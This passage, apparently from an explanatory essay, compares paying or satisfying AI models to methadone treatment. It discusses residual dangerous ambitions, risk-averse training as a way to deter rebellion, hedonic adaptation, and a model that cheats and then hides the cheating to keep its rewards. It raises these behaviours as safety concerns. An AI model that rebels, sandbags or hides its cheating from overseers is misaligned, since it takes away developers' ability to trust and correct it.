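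A substitute can also leave other motives with more influence. A patient who no longer spends his days looking for heroin can give more time to his children. Redwood Research hopes that a satisfied model would similarly put more effort into being helpful, but it also considers a model with 90% easily satisfied preferences and 10% dangerous ambitions. Satisfying the easy preferences could leave the ambitions to determine most of its behavior. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues more generally that a model with even one unlimited preference wouldn't be satisfied overall, just as a person who has enough air but wants to improve the world without limit isn't.

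One possible answer is to change a model's preferences as well as satisfy them. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training models to value additional resources less and less, so that they would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. A modest payment might then deter a model from a risky rebellion, even if it would always prefer a little more. This could work only until the model was powerful enough to rebel with little risk.

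A model may also develop something like tolerance. Redwood Research worries that a model might work less hard once it had received its reward. Developers could train it to try harder, but this might cause "hedonic adaptation", in which the old reward no longer satisfies it.

The model also keeps getting the rewards only if it isn't caught cheating. A methadone patient who takes heroin at the weekend may hide it from his clinic for fear of losing his prescription. A model that has cheated once would have a similar reason to hide it, and the more it valued the rewards, the stronger that reason would be.
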